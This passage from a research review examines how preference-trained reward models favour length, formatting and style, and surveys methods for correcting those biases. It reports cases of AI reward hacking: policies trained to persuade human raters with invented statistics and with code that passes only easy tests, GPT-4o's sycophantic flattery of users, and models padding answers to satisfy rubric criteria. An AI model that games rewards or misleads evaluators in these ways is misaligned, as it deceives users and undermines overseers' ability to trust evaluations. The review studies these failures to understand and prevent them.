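| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length reward reproduced most of the gain on WebGPT and all of it on the other two datasets, but length alone cannot explain its success. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length wrote answers averaging 118 tokens, and these won more often than answers chosen as the longest of eight samples, which averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the model from repeating itself or padding, so it could lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive.

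The judges were language models, which may favour length, and the evaluation did not measure correctness. A win rate of 58% is therefore poor evidence that a policy learned anything about quality from a reward model. Ordinary training may still have taught the policy something besides length, since two policies can have the same win rate for different reasons.

### How a formatting preference spreads

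Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced how a known bias in the labels affects the policy. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, after deleting every example that contained the formatting under study. They then added a few pairs whose responses differed only in bold text or a list, and labelled the formatted response as the winner. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs that also differed only in formatting.

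| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

At 0.70%, about 500 pairs were enough to create a strong preference. This is not very surprising, because those pairs were the only evidence about the format in the dataset, and the formatted response won in all of them. In ordinary data, formatted responses lose as well as win, so 500 extra pairs would probably matter less. Like other tests that use pairs differing in one feature, this one measures how consistently a reward model favours bold text, but not by how much.

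After DPO training with these reward models, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model wrote more bold text and more lists. This happened even with the reward model trained on no added pairs, which had almost no bias for or against lists. Lists may have become more common in that case because they accompanied some other quality that the reward model scored highly.

The training method also affected how much formatting the policy used. In ordinary DPO, the policy learns from one fixed set of ranked responses. In online DPO, it writes new responses after each round, and the reward model ranks those too. One round of online DPO on 20,000 pairs, starting from a model that used less formatting, produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds added more. Reinforcement learning, which is also online, produced more formatting than ordinary DPO. Zhang and colleagues report that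 best-of-n sampling exploits the same biases. Their explanation is that changing an answer's format is much easier than improving its content, so a policy trained to increase reward learns to change the format first.

Human voters like lists and bold text too, so the extra formatting is not necessarily a fault. The study measured how often the formats appeared, not whether the answers became less accurate as a result.

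### Style features inside the model

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of preference training works through style. Counting lists cannot show this, so they looked inside the model. They froze two Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion parameters, and added a small trainable component at one layer of each. A sparse autoencoder had already split that layer's activations into features with written descriptions, and the component could affect the model only by turning those features up or down. They trained the component on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a method related to DPO that does not compare the policy with a starting model.

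A language model then used the descriptions to pick out a group of style features, such as those for Markdown, lists and punctuation, and a group of "alignment" features, which concerned ethics, safety and honesty. Training more than doubled the share of active features that concerned style and roughly halved the share that concerned alignment.

To test which changes mattered, Ferrao and colleagues cancelled the component's effect on one group at a time and remeasured the training loss. The table converts their results into the percentage of the original improvement that disappeared.

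| Features no longer adjusted | Two-billion model | Nine-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1% | 6% |
| Style | 58% | 21% |
| Both | 65% | 45% |

Style clearly contributed more to the improvement than honesty or ethics did, and Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the policy used presentation as a proxy for quality. But alignment features are only a small part of content. Neither they nor the style features cover whether a proof is valid or an answer is relevant. In the larger model, more than half of the improvement remained without either group of features. That remainder could have come from better content, style features that the classifier missed, or something else.

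The larger model did not need the style features, either. When the researchers trained a new component that could not adjust them, it achieved about 96% of the original improvement in loss, compared with about 70% for the smaller model. At nine billion parameters, style seems to have been a convenient way to satisfy the preferences, but not the only one. Scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rose from 56.1% to 60.1% in the smaller model and from 62.1% to 62.8% in the larger one.

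These components are an imperfect guide to ordinary training. They made the models write incoherently and cut the larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.7% to 0.2%. Full fine-tuning with SimPO fits the same preferences without this damage, so it may rely on different features. The preference labels also came from the reward model ArmoRM, not directly from people.

### More approval without more correct answers

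*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval and correctness separately, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every benchmark test for the problem, 34 on average. Both models had seven billion parameters.

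Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer in the reading task. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run tests of their own. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena, and the other had learned from judgments of arguments about this kind of passage, made without a time limit. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

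| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong outputs had become more convincing. Raters had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes for reading both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

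The task-specific reward came from one task and from raters who could take their time, yet training on it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 24 points, the same increase as with general votes. Pooling therefore cannot be the only reason that preference training makes answers more appealing without making them more correct.

Each model learned not just a general style but what a correct answer looks like to someone checking its particular task, so appeal can be as task-specific as correctness. The reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. Before training, the coding model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a student wrote. After training, its wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests. They were also harder to read, which left students more dependent on those tests.

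The conditions made raters easy to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too many to read in three minutes, and the readers were only slightly better than chance even before the model was trained. People with more time would probably catch more errors. The programming result is also weak evidence about learned reward models, because its reward was a stand-in for human judgment.

### Explanations that people preferred

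An answer can also appeal to people without being useful to them. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task in which people decide whether a person or an AI model wrote a short social media post. Each post came with a list of things to look for, such as informal punctuation or neatly balanced contrasts.

The researchers collected 18,891 comparisons of these explanations from 1,819 people and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the data. They then used the reward model to train Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. In 550 trials, people preferred the trained model's explanations to ones from leading commercial models 62.2% of the time.

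In a separate experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,277 people to receive one kind of explanation or none, and estimated how often each group made the right decision.

| Explanation | All posts | AI-written posts | Human-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 45.4% | 55.0% |
| From the untrained model | 51.2% | 42.4% | 59.9% |
| Trained on preferences | 54.0% | 44.9% | 62.9% |
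| Trained for the model's own accuracy | 54.7% | 48.2% | 61.1% |
| Trained on people's decisions | 63.8% | 60.8% | 66.7% |

The preference-trained explanations may have helped a little. People were right 3.8 percentage points more often with them than with no explanation, but a rough calculation from the sample sizes gives a 95% interval from about zero to 8 points. All of the gain came from human-written posts, with no detectable difference on AI-written ones.

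The comparisons help explain why. When one explanation of an AI-written post pointed to an AI author and the other to a human author, people chose the one pointing to an AI only 50.8% of the time, a Bradley–Terry advantage of about 0.03. When one explanation was more than 50 words longer than the other, people chose the longer one 58.7% of the time.

Yet people's accuracy depended heavily on which way the explanation pointed. In the original data on AI-written posts, they were right 65.3% of the time when it pointed towards AI and 37.3% when it pointed towards a human. The preference labels contained almost none of this information, presumably because the raters could not tell who had written the post either. Every comparison here came from the same task, so pooling did not cause this failure either.

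When Shu and colleagues rewarded the model only for classifying posts correctly, it reached 85.6% accuracy, but readers given its explanations reached 54.7%. Readers' accuracy improved substantially only when the reward was based on predictions of what they would decide.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A similar gap between immediate approval and usefulness appeared in ChatGPT after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind it, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

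In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later said, in an account quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's usual evaluations did not detect the problem. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". But according to the news summary *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company decided to launch the model because users in comparison tests liked it. User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to launch, so the launch tests were poorly suited to revealing that the model had learned to seek approval.

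This is an imperfect test of pooled preference pairs, because a thumbs-up rates a single reply rather than comparing two, and it often comes from the person the reply flatters. The update also included several other changes, so the new reward may explain only part of the result. If the main reward had been restraining sycophancy, OpenAI's existing signals must have captured something besides what pleases users in the moment.

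### Gains in task performance

Preference training can improve performance on tasks with right answers, although the evidence is uneven. Ferrao and colleagues tested the two Gemma models before and after full fine-tuning with SimPO, using exam questions from MMLU and school maths problems from GSM8K.

| Model | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two billion, before | 30.1% | 55.8% | 53.5% |
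| Two billion, after | 50.3% | 61.4% | 4.4% |
| Nine billion, before | 33.9% | 61.0% | 75.7% |
| Nine billion, after | 58.2% | 59.4% | 77.8% |

The gains on MMLU are too large to come from new knowledge. The nine-billion-parameter model could already solve three-quarters of the maths problems, so its score of 34% on four-option questions probably means it was not answering in the expected format. Training on preferences may have fixed the format, which would still help users, since an answer in the wrong format is often useless. But the gains are not evidence that the model reasons better.

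The smaller model's collapse in maths does not seem typical. Ferrao and colleagues trained that model themselves, while the larger one was a public release from the developers of SimPO, and its maths score rose slightly. With careful training, a policy can learn general preferences without losing its maths ability. It is less clear whether that ability can improve, since maths prompts in the RLHF stage did slight harm in *Nemotron-Cascade*.

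Some of Singhal and colleagues' results also suggest that models learn more than style. On Stack, about half of the reward gain was unrelated to length. When they balanced the Stack data so that longer answers didn't win more often, the resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's. Simulated judges preferred these answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time.

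As a control, Wen and colleagues trained with the same algorithm but rewarded actual correctness. Correctness rose, and the model's remaining errors misled raters far less often. Since the algorithm could improve the models, the failure in the main experiment came from rewards that did not distinguish right answers from convincing wrong ones.

Those rewards were weak by current standards. The WebGPT reward model that Singhal and colleagues used agreed with human choices on 61.5% of new pairs, compared with 55.7% for always choosing the longer answer. If a reward model usually identifies correct answers, as the best Skywork V2 model does on PPE, a policy trained on it should give answers that are more correct as well as more appealing, at least until it produces wrong answers that the reward model fails to detect.

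## Attempts to reduce the general signal, and what they reveal

Reducing a reward model's reliance on general preferences tests whether they only contaminate the reward or also carry information about quality. The model should identify better answers more often in the first case and less often in the second, although its measured accuracy can also fall simply because the raters who labelled the test share those preferences. Smaller interventions have had mixed results. Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps raised accuracy in the experiments by Mao and colleagues, while removing the length direction from newer reward models barely changed which maths solutions they picked. Bharadwaj and colleagues improved agreement with people by penalising jargon and vagueness, but worsened it by penalising lists.

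### Borrowing responses from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) begins with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. A contextual signal depends on the prompt and both responses, and captures how much better one response meets the request. An artifact, such as length or a stock opening phrase, depends only on the responses. The contextual signal influences the rater's choice, and the artifact may influence it too. Ordinary preference pairs may fit the graph equally well with or without an arrow from the artifact to the choice.

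To separate them, the researchers add pairs in which the prompt has to matter:

1. They shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own two responses and four borrowed from other prompts.
2. They pair each of the prompt's own responses with each borrowed one and label the prompt's own response the winner, which gives eight pairs.
3. They pair the borrowed responses with one another and label each pair a tie, which gives six more.

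Even a response that lost its original comparison beats a borrowed one, on the assumption that it was still an acceptable answer.

Across all the pairs from step 2, every response wins four times and loses four times. If a scorer ignores the prompt, its score gaps between winners and losers must therefore add up to zero, so its average loss on these pairs can't fall below 0.69, the loss from guessing. Many of the new pairs were too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues checked a random half of them and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's prediction was off by at least 0.2. Adding these pairs enlarged the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

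Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The researchers then used each reward model to label data for DPO and tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the judge would prefer a policy's answers if length made no difference, rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The ordinary win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, and answers became about 30% shorter.

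Much of this improvement seems to come from length. ODIN, an earlier method that separates a length score from a quality score, achieved more than three-quarters of the gain, with a length-controlled win rate of 48.3% in the same test. The ties, which directly discourage a preference between two irrelevant responses, made little difference. The win rate was 51.7% without them.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that training on the enlarged dataset removes the artifact's influence, but the proof relies on the labels of the added pairs. The original pairs keep any bias their raters had, so a model could use relevance to reject borrowed responses and still use length to choose between two relevant ones. In practice, the method does weaken artifacts. When the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning responses in the training data, best-of-n sampling selected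 that phrase less often with the corrected reward model than with the ordinary one.

### One response under two prompts

A borrowed response is usually about another subject, which makes it easy to reject. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, use a finer contrast. They first confirmed a problem with their reward models, which still gave the same response the higher score in more than 85% of pairs when the researchers replaced each prompt with a random one or with the words "empty prompt".

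Their method keeps the response fixed and changes the prompt. Each original pair yields two new comparisons:

- The winning response appears with its original prompt x and with a copy, x₁, that adds a length limit the response breaks. The score under x should be higher.
- The losing response appears with x and with a copy, x₂, that adds a length limit the response meets. The score under x₂ should be higher.

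The Bradley–Terry loss then compares prompts instead of responses:

loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x₁, winner)) − λ log σ(r(x₂, loser) − r(x, loser))

Here λ sets the relative weight of the two comparisons. Because the response is the same on both sides, the prompt-free reward cancels, and only the part of the reward that depends on the prompt can lower the loss.

That part includes the constant for each prompt, so a model could satisfy the comparisons for winners by giving every prompt with a length limit a lower score, whatever the response. The comparisons for losers penalise this. When Cai and colleagues trained models on only one type of comparison, accuracy on length requests was between 33% and 46%, worse than guessing.

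To test whether reward models could judge content regardless of length, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, making the preferred response longer in one version and shorter in the other. Ordinary reward models chose correctly 54% to 61% of the time, ODIN 56% to 68%, and models trained with the new comparisons 70% to 73%. The researchers also trained a small policy with the seven-billion-parameter reward models. With the new reward model, its answers beat those of its starting model 49.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% under the ordinary reward, and were less than half as long.

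These results suggest that models had been relying on length instead of better evidence, at least on the OpenAssistant dataset. They also show that the form of the added data matters. Cai and colleagues tried the more obvious approach of adding a length limit to the prompt and choosing the response that met it. Models quickly learned to enforce the limits but became worse at judging content, much as they did with Mao and colleagues' reversed-instruction pairs.

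### Rebuilding the prompt from the answer

Length limits cover only one kind of request. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for a more general measure of whether an answer reflects its prompt. They assume that an answer's embedding is the sum of a part derived from the prompt's intent and a part unrelated to that intent, such as padding or flattery.

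They collect four answers to each of 20,000 prompts, three of them from different language models. A sparse autoencoder reduces each answer to 192 active features, and a simple decoder learns to predict the prompt's embedding from those features. The four answers vary in style but share a prompt, so the decoder does best by relying on what they have in common. Each answer's score, s, is the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings, so a low score means the answer reflects its prompt well.

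The score then enters the reward model's training loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) + k × [s(chosen) − s(rejected)])

Suppose the labels alone would lead to a reward gap of 0.4, and the chosen answer reflects the prompt better, making the added term −0.3. The reward gap and the added term must still sum to 0.4, so the gap grows to 0.7. If the rejected answer reflected the prompt better by the same amount, the gap would shrink to 0.1. With enough data, the learned reward is an ordinary reward minus k × s.

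Lu and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with their own version of the borrowed-response method. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for nine-billion-parameter models.

| Category | Ordinary training | Borrowed responses | Prompt-intent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.4% | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| Harder chat | 63.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 89.7% | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Reasoning | 82.9% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
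| All pairs | 83.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% |

Both corrections raised overall accuracy, but the results by category are unstable. In Lu and colleagues' study, borrowed responses improved reasoning and hurt safety. In the original study by Liu and colleagues, safety rose from 78.5% to 83.9% and reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the data and had to adapt the method to a different type of reward model. Neither study is enough to conclude that general preferences matter more in one of these categories.

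It is also unclear why the prompt-intent score helps. The decoder ranked an original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, so it resists those changes. But it could not distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, with an accuracy of 48.7%. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the score adds something the labels lack. The gain would then come from weakening artifacts, since the score does not measure which of two relevant answers raters preferred. An arbitrary score of the same size would have been a useful control. The researchers also report results for the value of k that worked best.

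With best-of-8 sampling, the length-controlled win rate rose only slightly, from 48.3% to 49.9%. The change was clearer in a test with rewritten answers. The ordinary reward model chose an on-topic answer over one that drifted off the subject 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, while the corrected model chose the on-topic answer 64.2% of the time.

Fit to the prompt is not always desirable. An answer that complies with a dangerous request reveals much more about the request than a refusal does, so it can score higher. Lu and colleagues therefore do not apply the score to the most extreme 7% or so of pairs, but safety accuracy still falls a little. They also warn that a relevant answer can score well even if it is false.

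### Reward models without human preferences

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) remove the influence of raters' tastes by building preference pairs without raters. They cut passages of mathematical web text in two and treat the first part as the prompt. The true continuation is the chosen response, and the continuations of the other passages in the same training batch are the rejected ones.

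A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons, in which each continuation wins 31 times and loses 31 times. As with the borrowed responses, a scorer that ignores the prompt can do no better than chance, so anything the reward model learns must involve how well a continuation fits the text before it.

Training a three-billion-parameter model on just 11 million tokens of this text raised its average score on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points. Its maths score rose by up to 16.1 points and its safety score by 5.4. How well a continuation fits its context evidently carries some information about quality, perhaps because a continuation of a calculation has to agree with the calculation to fit.

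The gain was much larger when the wrong continuations were harder to tell from the right one. Cutting the text only between sentences filled each batch with unrelated passages, and the average gain was 0.8 points. Allowing cuts within sentences left more neighbouring passages from the same document in a batch, which produced the gain of 7.7 points. The model learned little from recognising the right subject and much more from telling apart continuations on the same subject. Randomly borrowed responses probably also teach a model little, because it can reject them by subject alone.

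The researchers also used their 7-billion-parameter reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on maths. The table compares this reward model with two Skywork V2 reward models, which were trained on curated preference pairs.

| Reward used | MATH (competition problems) | GSM8K (school problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 26.8% | 78.9% |
| Reward model before any training | 39.9% | 81.2% |
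| Reward model trained on web text | 42.0% | 82.3% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.2 3B | 43.9% | 81.9% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9% | 83.3% |

Reward models trained on web text did about as well here as those trained on curated preferences, but an untrained reward model with a random final layer already produced most of the improvement on MATH. Training on web text added about two points on MATH and one on GSM8K. Fan and colleagues regard the approach as a foundation to combine with human feedback. It is of little use for questions of taste or values, where the next passage of a web page is a poor guide to what a user wants.

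### When removing length costs accuracy

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that length corrections can make a reward model worse. One such correction, length balancing, adjusts the training data so that longer responses no longer win more often. They trained models on WebGPT and divided the test pairs by whether the longer or the shorter response had won.

| Training method | Accuracy | Errors where the longer response won | Errors where the shorter response won |
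|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing for length reduced errors on pairs where the shorter response had won, but more than doubled them on pairs where the longer one had won. Some of this trade-off is unavoidable because the pairs are grouped by which response won, not by what the prompt asked for, so a model that stops using length must lose its advantage on pairs where the longer response won. The fall in overall accuracy is more informative because it shows that length had helped predict these raters' choices.

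ODIN lowered accuracy here but raised it for most of the models that Cai and colleagues tested, probably because the tests differ. Cai and colleagues balanced the lengths of their test responses, so favouring length could not help, whereas in WebGPT the longer response wins more often. Neither test can show whether the WebGPT raters were right to prefer longer answers.

Evidence from trained policies also counts against balancing in this case. GPT-4o preferred the balanced model's policy on 25% of prompts and the ordinary one on 45%. The balanced policy's answers had an average length of 125, down from 198 before reinforcement learning, so balancing had gone too far. But on Stack, Singhal and colleagues found that simulated judges preferred the balanced policy. Length evidently carries more useful information in some datasets than in others.

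The last row of the table shows the alternative that Bu and colleagues propose, in which the prompt determines how much length should count:

reward = quality(x, y) + w(x) × length score(x, y)

This method was one point more accurate than ordinary training, and its policy beat the ordinary one by 37% to 28%. On Reddit data, the model relied on length more in topics where people's ratings tracked length more closely, so it treated length as a partly task-specific preference rather than a general one, which is closer to how people use it.

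More thorough removal of general preferences could also remove task-specific signal. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model so that its activations contain as little information as possible about differences in length, format or sycophancy, including non-linear relationships that simpler methods miss. The paper reports better policies on several benchmarks. If the method worked perfectly for length, though, the reward model could no longer tell whether an answer met a 100-word limit.

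### Corrections that move the problem

Suppressing one general preference can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with the reward model Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = Skywork score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

As the penalty weight λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 but predicted correctness less well (AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.65). Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and sycophancy showed no clear change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

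Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Reward models already tend to penalise hedging, and hedging takes extra words, so training a policy to be brief further favours dropping it. The experiment does not show that overconfidence caused the wrong answers, because shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that helped the model.

A benchmark of fixed responses would not have revealed any of this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a benchmark can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every response is known. In their proof, only the policy at the start of training changes; the reward model, correction and benchmark stay the same. Depending on that policy, the same correction can succeed, succeed while strengthening another bias, shift the bias without any benefit,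 or remove something useful.

The remedy is to train or select with the corrected reward and measure what changes, including features the correction did not target. None of the 30 published works surveyed on corrections reports enough to rule out the substitution of one bias for another. Twelve show better policies but do not check for new biases.

One of the retested corrections comes from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend after training. That study reports consistent improvements in length-controlled win rates. In the retest, the average correlation between reward and length across all AlpacaEval responses fell from 0.32 to 0.04. This pooled figure hid a change within prompts, where all four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had favoured either direction before.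 Win rates rose in two cases and fell in two others.

Some of the harm comes from applying the penalty before responses are compared. The reinforcement learning algorithm that Lamparth and colleagues used samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four responses have quality scores of 0.80, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.68, and the two weaker ones are short enough to get a bonus of 0.10. The scores become 0.80, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.78, with an average of 0.79. Training now discourages the second-best response and reinforces the third-best.

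In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that one existing method reversed the direction of training in this way for about 12% of responses. Their own method uses quality alone to select which responses to reinforce, then gives the shorter ones a bonus. Its answers were about 32% shorter than those from training on quality alone, and it kept 98% to 102% of the average improvement in benchmark scores, compared with 68% to 76% for two earlier methods. Much of the extra length could therefore be removed without losing quality, although the earlier methods had lost some.

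A more troubling result in the same study came from training on the general reward before any length control. For GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model with 30 billion parameters, scores from a GPT-4.1 judge rose from 28.3 to 60.2 on difficult prompts and from 47.5 to 80.6 on creative writing. But its score on IFBench, which tests whether models follow exact instructions, fell from 53.0 to 40.1, and was 39.0 with length control. The answers had become more appealing but worse at following specific requests, for reasons that length does not explain.

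### Replacing preferences with criteria

Instead of correcting a pooled reward, developers can write down what each prompt requires. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. A judge, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met (1) or not (0), and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

One criterion for the request to explain vaccines in one sentence would be "is one sentence long". The four-paragraph response would fail it, no matter how much raters liked its headings.

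*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) extracts such criteria from each instruction and checks them with AI judges and, where possible, small programs. Of the several rewards the study used to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, only the checklist reward improved scores on all five benchmarks. Scores rose by 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which test instruction following, and by 3 on the more general Arena-Hard. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to medicine and science, and reports gains on both tasks with checkable answers and rubric-based evaluations.

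These gains suggest that pooled rewards missed task-specific information that a policy could learn. But using criteria reintroduces some familiar problems. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a judge applying the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Completeness improved by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

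About 90% of the rubric's weight was on statements that an answer should include, such as a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy. The model learned to make more claims, some of them wrong, because each extra claim might satisfy a criterion and few criteria penalised errors. A reward written for one specific question can therefore produce long answers without any general preference for length. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a stronger judge reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because even a perfectly applied rubric can leave out relevance, precision or brevity.

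Developers have started to address these gaps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some criteria at random during training so that a policy cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Both methods still require a person or a model to identify what a good answer needs.

Rubrics can also reintroduce general preferences. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both for predicting the winners in preference pairs. If raters chose longer answers, a criterion such as "gives a thorough explanation" will earn a high reward even when the prompt doesn't call for thoroughness. Because the criteria are readable, a person can notice and remove this one more easily than a bias inside a numerical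 score.

Verifiable rewards are the least influenced by raters' tastes, but *RUBAS* (2026) points out that many real tasks need judgment on several qualities at once. Even in maths and code, where these rewards work best, they can credit a correct final answer reached through invalid steps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise such steps. The same survey cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone.

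The hardest cases for both are requests where people can recognise a good answer but can't specify it in advance. A rubric for a condolence letter can require the right name and a suitable length, but whether the letter comforts anyone depends on the reader. Developers still need human preferences for such tasks. For condolence letters, the most useful preferences would come from people who judge that kind of letter and know who will read it.
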